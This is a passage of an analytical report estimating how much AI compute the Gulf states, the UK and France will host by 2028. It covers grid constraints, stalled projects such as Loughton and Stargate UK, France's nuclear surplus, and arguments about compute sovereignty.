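Supporters of the Gulf sites argue that the United States needs the sites to stay ahead of China. The Middle East Institute says American companies should build with partners overseas to increase their total compute. Andrew Feldman, whose company Cerebras sells AI chips to G42, argues that easier exports keep a friendly country using American technology. The UAE cut its AI ties with China in 2023, according to a report that DW cites, and G42 has tried to disengage from Huawei.

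Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the UAE "a backdoor for China" after the July exemption. Chinese companies could get the chips through smugglers or rent them remotely. He also argued that sales to the UAE would worsen the chip shortage in the United States and slow construction there.

The shortage argument is the weaker one. If every chip in the Gulf's central case went to the United States instead, the US total for 2028 would rise by about 1.5 per cent. Some of those chips might also sit unused at first, because power is scarce at many American sites.

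The risk of Chinese access is harder to dismiss. If Chinese developers rented a tenth of the Gulf's compute, they would gain about 200,000 H100e, roughly twice the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. November's rule on remote access forbids rentals on that scale without a licence, but enforcement depends on operators knowing who their customers are. They are more likely to know this at a site that OpenAI and Oracle run for OpenAI's own use than at one that rents to many tenants.

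The Commerce Department made its 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish them. Until it does, outsiders can't judge how well the sites would detect a missing server or a Chinese tenant hiding its identity. The requirements also offer little protection against missiles, which gives American companies a reason not to depend on the Gulf for compute they couldn't replace elsewhere.

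## How much compute will the United Kingdom and France have by 2028?

The United Kingdom will probably have about 0.8 million H100e running at the end of 2028 (plausible range 0.3 to 2 million), and France about 1.1 million (0.2 to 3 million). Together they would host about 1 per cent of the world's compute, much the same as the Gulf states. Both can buy American chips without a licence. The UK's main problem is that new sites can't get electricity soon enough. France has plenty of electricity, but most of its compute in 2028 depends on campuses that haven't opened yet.

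The UK and France probably have a little under half a million H100e between them today, perhaps 250,000 in the UK and 200,000 in France, though either figure could be wrong by half. Europe 2031, a scenario by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, projects that Europe's AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, enough for roughly 1.5 million H100e. Most of that is in the Nordic countries.

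Better British figures are hard to find. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) says there is no regularly updated official source on data centres. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) counts 348 live sites of all kinds, while *Data Centres and Britain's AI Future* (Balavadze, 2026) counts 565. Balavadze puts the UK's computing capacity per person at about a third of the American level. The gap in AI chips is far wider, with about 88 H100e per thousand people in the United States and about four in the UK.

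### The 420-exaflop target

The British government runs the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The technology ministry, DSIT, aims to expand it from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030 (*UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.

Almost all of the current capacity is in one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which have the same rated speed as an H100, so it is worth about 5,400 H100e. Dividing 21 exaflops by the number of chips gives about 3,850 trillion operations per second for each. That is close to the H100's sparse 8-bit rating of 3,958 trillion, and nearly twice its dense rating. The target therefore converts like this:

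420 exaflops ÷ 3,958 trillion operations per second = 106,000 H100e

Dividing by the dense rating gives 212,000, which is twice the correct figure. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map of the public machines, also uses 3,958 trillion per H100. It lists one other machine with a published AI rating, Dawn in Cambridge, at 1 exaflop. Dawn uses Intel chips, and its rating could equal 250 to 1,000 H100e, depending on the number format.

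The target could also be easier to meet, because the roadmap doesn't say which number format the 420 exaflops refer to. If officials counted new chips by their dense 4-bit speed, 28,000 GB300s (only 71,000 H100e) would be enough.

By international standards, 106,000 H100e is modest. It is about as much as Huawei's Horinger campus should have this month, and 7 per cent of what Colossus 2 in Tennessee has now. About 12,000 Rubin chips could supply it, using 60 to 70 megawatts. To meet the target on time, British public compute would have to grow 1.8-fold a year. World compute is growing faster than that, so the British public share would be smaller in 2030 than in 2025.

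Much of the new capacity will probably arrive after 2028. The government has set aside over £1 billion for the expansion and expects annual spending to reach £300 million only in 2029. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 60 to 70 megawatts of Rubins would cost about £1.4 billion. The budget could still cover this if chips get cheaper or private partners pay part of the cost, and DSIT is looking for such partners.

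DSIT also plans to spend up to £750 million on a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. It will run scientific simulations as well as AI and has no published AI rating, so it is hard to convert into H100e.

Even 420 exaflops may fall short of public-sector demand. The UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* estimates that this demand could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, largely because of AI in healthcare. That much power would run about 340,000 H100e of Rubin chips, three times the target.

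### What happened to Nvidia's 120,000 chips?

NVIDIA (2025) announced in September that it and its partners would bring up to 120,000 Blackwell chips to the UK. If all were GB300s, they would add 304,000 H100e, probably more than the whole country has now. According to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*, an Nvidia vice-president said that the British cloud company Nscale would deploy 60,000 of the chips and that CoreWeave would bring the total to 120,000 by the end of 2026.

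The date was vague from the start. NVIDIA's *The UK's 'Goldilocks Moment for AI'* gave only "up to 60,000" chips by 2026. Nscale's share had also grown quickly. Three months earlier, at London Tech Week, its commitment was 10,000 chips, according to NVIDIA's *'AI Maker, Not an AI Taker'*.

Two projects made up about 54,000 of Nscale's 60,000 chips, and neither will open this year. The first was a data centre at Loughton in Essex, where Microsoft was going to rent a supercomputer with 23,040 chips. The site's planned power was 50 megawatts, with room to grow to 90 (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). It was supposed to get grid power by the end of 2026. In October Nscale learned that the connection wouldn't come until the 2030s, and Microsoft pulled out (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Nscale still intends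 to build there and is looking for another source of power.

The second was Stargate UK, which OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale planned for north-east England. It would have started with 8,000 chips and could have grown to 31,000. OpenAI paused it in April and said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Nobody had applied for planning permission at the main site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

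At most about 66,000 of the 120,000 chips could therefore be running this month, unless Nscale has filled sites it hasn't announced. Nearly all of them would be CoreWeave's. Neither CoreWeave nor Nvidia appears to have published a delivery count, so the true number could be much lower. One smaller Nscale project is going ahead at three sites owned by the telecoms company BT, with up to 14 megawatts, enough for 4,000 to 5,000 GB300s.

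Nscale, a British company, has found it easier to build abroad. It is supplying 66,000 Rubin GPUs to a Microsoft campus in Sines, Portugal. These would provide about 580,000 H100e, more than twice as much compute as the whole UK probably hosts today.

The British government added to the confusion by publicising pledges without checking them. It announced a £1.9 billion contract with Nscale that nobody had signed, and DSIT admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". In another case, Media Stream AI claimed to have bought 10,000 GPUs from Lenovo, but Lenovo told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it hadn't sold the company any (*He says he's built 'sovereign AI' data centres across the UK*, 2026).

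The table shows the status of the main British projects in December 2026.

| UK project | Public or private | Status | Size | H100e when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Public | Running | 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 |
| Dawn, Cambridge | Public | Running | 1 exaflop | 250–1,000 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Public | Planned for 2027 | Up to £750 million | Not disclosed |
| Rest of the 420-exaflop target | Public | Planned for 2030 | 398 exaflops | 100,000 |
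| CoreWeave's share of the Nvidia plan | Private | Deliveries not disclosed | About 60,000 chips | 152,000 |
| Nscale and BT | Private | Going ahead | 14 MW | 10,000–12,000 if GB300s |
| Nscale, Loughton | Private | No grid power until the 2030s | 23,040 chips | 58,000 |
| Stargate UK | Private | Paused | 8,000–31,000 chips | 20,000–78,000 |
| AI Growth Zones | Private | Five named by January 2026 | 500 MW or more each by 2030 | 850,000 each if Rubins |

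In AI Growth Zones, the government promises help with planning and power. By January 2026 it had named Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. DSIT wants several sites of at least 500 megawatts by 2030, including one of more than a gigawatt. It forecasts that the country will need 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by then, three times the capacity of all its data centres in 2025. Zone status alone didn't secure a tenant for the Stargate UK sites, which Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* places in the North East zone.

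### Grid queues and electricity prices

British developers face a long queue for grid connections. Ingham reports, citing the regulator Ofgem, that the capacity of contracted offers to large electricity users rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts. The data centres now operating in the UK use about 2 gigawatts in total. Most of the 80 gigawatts will never be built, but speculative projects can hold places in the queue that serious ones need.

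Ofgem has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for large data centres. Developers would pay it when they accepted a connection and lose it if they left the queue early. A 90-megawatt site like Loughton would pay between £21 million and £64 million. Ofgem says the fee is 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of an average project's cost, which implies a cost of about £9.5 million per megawatt. That is less than half of Epoch AI's figure for a complete AI data centre, so Ofgem's average probably excludes the chips. For an AI project, the fee would therefore be a smaller share of the cost than Ofgem's percentages suggest, but it should still discourage developers who have neither customers nor financing. Ofgem's consultation closed in September, so the fee will do little for sites that need power by 2028.

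Electricity is also expensive in Britain, where industrial users pay roughly four times as much as those in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web. In the Carnegie study, doubling the electricity price cut the value of the American site by $441 million, so quadrupling it would cut the value by about $1.3 billion, or 13 per cent. That is enough to send a company to Norway if it has the choice, but some customers will pay more to keep their data in Britain or to be close to their users. Waiting until the 2030s for a grid connection is much worse, because the chips generate no revenue until then.

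The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argues that the UK government should include AI's power demand in its national energy plans and speed up grid connections. Such reforms could help a lot after 2028. The Carnegie study puts the time from approval to opening at 34 months for a British project, so a site that opens by the end of 2028 would typically have needed approval by February 2026.

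Sites already under construction are a better guide to compute in 2028 than sites that are only planned. CITP counted 0.87 gigawatts under construction at the end of 2025, and another 10.88 gigawatts that had a permit or had only been announced. Both figures cover data centres of all kinds, many of which will hold few AI chips.

### France's gigawatt campuses

France has much larger plans. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. If investors spent all of it on AI data centres, it would pay for roughly 4 gigawatts at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt.

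The best-known project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. The Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral announced it in May 2025. They planned to begin construction in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. At the February summit, the UAE had promised a gigawatt campus in France, so counting both would probably count the same compute twice.

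| French project | Public or private | Status or original schedule | Size | H100e when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, near Paris | Public | Running | 1,456 H100s, plus older chips | At least 1,500 |
| Alice Recoque, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Public | Ordered in 2025 | About 12 MW | Perhaps 10,000–20,000 |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Private | Financed in March 2026, due to open mid-year | 13,800 chips, 44 MW | 35,000 |
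| Fouju | Private, with Bpifrance | Announced, first part due in 2028 | 1.4 GW | 2.2–2.5 million if Rubins |
| Fluidstack | Private | Announced in February 2025 for 2026 | 1 GW | 1.6–1.8 million if Rubins |
| Data4, Cambrai | Private | Announced in 2025 | Up to 1 GW | 1.6–1.8 million if Rubins |

The last three rows account for nearly all of the announced compute but should have little effect on the total running today. Europe 2031 gives a figure of 2 gigawatts for the whole continent, which is too low for France to have a full gigawatt.

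The public machines are small. The H100s in Jean Zay, the main computer that French researchers use for AI, provide about a quarter as much compute as Isambard-AI. Alice Recoque will be one of Europe's fastest machines for scientific work, but its design favours the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need, which H100e doesn't measure.

Mistral is further along than the campuses. It borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). At 2,900 to 3,400 watts per GB300, the chips would need 40 to 47 megawatts, consistent with the 44 megawatts planned for the site.

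Mistral now wants up to a gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). It has begun to sell that compute before building it. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) names five buyers: the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping line CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts. Their multi-year commitments should make it easier for Mistral to borrow.

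Mistral will need to borrow a lot. It raised €3 billion in September, partly for infrastructure (Uffindell, 2026, *Mistral AI Raises €3bn for Sovereign AI*), but that would cover little more than a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt. Some of the capacity will be outside France, so only part of it belongs in a French total.

### Nuclear power and prepared sites

France's main advantage is that it already generates more electricity than it uses. Nuclear plants supply about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average of about 10 gigawatts. That is three times what the Fouju, Fluidstack and Cambrai data centres would need together at full size. Over a year, France could run all three without building another power station, though the surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings.

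A data centre also needs a grid connection, and France has had a head start here too. In February 2025 the government published a list of 35 sites it considered suitable for data centres. The state-owned power company EDF offered four more, with a combined 2 gigawatts of grid connections. These sites can save a developer years because they already have high-voltage lines. The grid operator, RTE, has also created a fast track for very large sites close to its main lines. Nscale's site at Loughton lacked this kind of preparation. The company had customers and a supply of chips, but a few months before the site was due to be connected, the connection was delayed by years.

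Mistral wants France to keep this cheap power for European companies, arguing that American firms would otherwise buy it to produce AI services and sell those back at far higher prices (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) also describes the dispute.

The case against a reservation is that European customers may not fill the campuses, and lenders prefer a hyperscaler's lease. Mistral itself agreed in July to let Microsoft use part of its European GPU capacity, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Under Mistral's plan, an American company could still use French power, but it would rent the chips from a French company. Until 2028 the argument is more about who earns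 the profit than who gets the electricity, because the power surplus is larger than anything developers could connect by then.

### Is the Europe 2031 forecast too optimistic?

Europe 2031 gives a much more optimistic forecast for Europe than the figures given here. It projects that Europe's share of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 5 per cent now to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5 per cent in 2031. Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37 per cent of that, nearly 8 gigawatts, in France. Norway and Germany would come next with 9 per cent each.

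Juijn and colleagues estimated the figures for the world and for Europe separately. They based the world total on AI 2027's forecast, but slowed its growth to allow for supply-chain shortages, which gave about 370 gigawatts in 2031. As a check, they estimated that the world will have around 700 of the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. If half of those machines' capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts. For Europe, Juijn and colleagues listed every existing or announced AI data centre of at least 10 megawatts that they could find, and assumed that most of the projects would go ahead.

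To reach the 2028 figure, Europe would have to build very fast. If world growth slows smoothly, the forecast implies roughly 110 gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2028 and 160 at the end. Europe's 8 per cent share would be 9 to 13 gigawatts. Europe is expected to have 2 gigawatts at the end of this year, so it would have at most two years to add at least 7 gigawatts, and perhaps 11.

Experience elsewhere suggests that most of the planned 11 gigawatts won't open. Uptime Institute's expectations for very large campuses imply that between 25 and 37.5 per cent will. Applying that to the 11 gigawatts gives Europe 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2028, or 3 to 4 per cent of the world total, which would mean that its share was falling.

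The British projects fit this pattern. Loughton still had a tenant and a promised grid connection when Europe 2031 last updated its forecast in June, but had lost both by the end of October. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some announced sites won't open, but argues that it has also missed projects that aren't public yet, so the errors partly cancel. This argument is reasonable for 2031 but weaker for 2028, because a site that nobody has announced by now has little time to open.

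Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would give Europe 15 per cent of the world's compute by 2031. Most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031. It would probably not increase the world total, since chipmakers are already producing close to their limit. About 9 percentage points of Europe's gain would come from the American share.

### Low, central and high figures for 2028

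The table gives thousands of H100e running at the end of 2028.

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: running now | 120 | 250 | 400 |
| UK: private sites under construction | 140 | 440 | 1,200 |
| UK: new public machines | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| UK: other private sites | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| **UK total** | **270** | **830** | **2,080** |
| France: running now | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| France: new Mistral sites | 0 | 150 | 400 |
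| France: gigawatt campuses | 0 | 400 | 1,700 |
| France: new public machines | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| France: other private sites | 100 | 300 | 700 |
| **France total** | **205** | **1,065** | **3,175** |

For the British sites under construction, the central case assumes that AI chips use 40 per cent of the 0.87 gigawatts, split evenly between GB300s and Rubins. The low case assumes 20 per cent, all for GB300s, and the high case assumes 80 per cent, all for Rubins. Some of these sites have opened since CITP's count, so the first two British rows may overlap slightly.

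Large cloud companies could change the British total more than any named project. Microsoft plans $15 billion of capital spending in the UK from 2025 to 2028. Losing Loughton need not reduce that spending if Microsoft builds elsewhere in the country. The money would pay for up to half a gigawatt, or about 850,000 H100e if all of it were spent on Rubins. Alphabet has a £5 billion data centre at Waltham Cross, according to AI Magazine (2026). Neither company has published how many AI chips it will put in Britain.

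The central estimate for France includes 400,000 H100e across the three gigawatt-scale campuses, equal to about 240 megawatts of Rubins. But Fouju's first part will probably either open in time and supply more than that, or slip into 2029 and supply nothing. This uncertainty is larger than the gap between the best estimates for the two countries, so France may not have more compute than the UK.

France's figure would be far higher if Europe 2031 were right about France having 37 per cent of Europe's capacity. That share of the capacity projected for 2028 would be 3 to 5 gigawatts, or 5 to 8 million H100e. To reach it, all three campuses would have to open at nearly full size within two years.

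### What does compute at home secure?

Governments often justify this spending by the risk of losing access to foreign technology. This happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses and government users in allied countries losing access without warning.

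More data centres in Britain or France wouldn't have prevented this. The order covered the models, so a British site full of GB300s would have lost access to those models too. Domestic compute helps in such a case only if the country has another model to run on it.

Supporters of national compute rightly point out that companies including Mistral publish the weights of some of their models, which anyone with enough chips can run. Based on AgentPerf's first results, a British public fleet of 106,000 H100e could run about 2.4 million coding agents at the benchmark's slowest accepted speed if it consisted of GB300s. That would be enough to supply a large part of the public sector in an emergency.

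However, the substitutes are weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test by British and American government institutes in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. Relying on Chinese models also brings political risks, and a European government might not want them in its defence systems.

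Training a leading model is a harder goal. The 420-exaflop fleet could repeat the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model, in about four and a half months if it did nothing else and ran as efficiently as Meta's chips did in 2024. But the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a model like Grok 4 would be far behind by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries like Britain can realistically control how they run AI and what happens to their data, but can't keep up with the leaders in training. They recommend combining guaranteed access, open models and shared regional capacity.

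Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will "think twice" about cutting off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute. This could be true of Europe as a whole if American developers came to depend on its data centres. The argument is much less convincing for one country with half a per cent of the total, because at the rate the world is adding chips, an American company could replace that capacity elsewhere within weeks.

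The UK and France also depend on imported chips, since neither has a domestic replacement for Nvidia. A country can keep using the chips it has installed after an export ban, which is an advantage over renting compute abroad. But if the UK or France stopped receiving chips today, its compute would stay the same while the world's grew four- to sixfold by the end of 2028.

CITP finds that a small number of global companies own or control almost all British data-centre capacity. If the British government ordered an American-owned site to give hospitals priority, the US government could order the opposite. Publicly owned machines and those of a company like Mistral are less exposed to this risk, which is the best argument for paying more for them.

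The economic case for hosting compute is weaker than the security case. Loughton would have created 250 permanent jobs for £2 billion, or one for every £8 million. A country can also get many of AI's benefits by renting chips in Norway or Portugal, where power is cheaper. A sensible approach for Britain would be to keep enough compute at home for work that must not be interrupted, and to rent the rest from several friendly countries.
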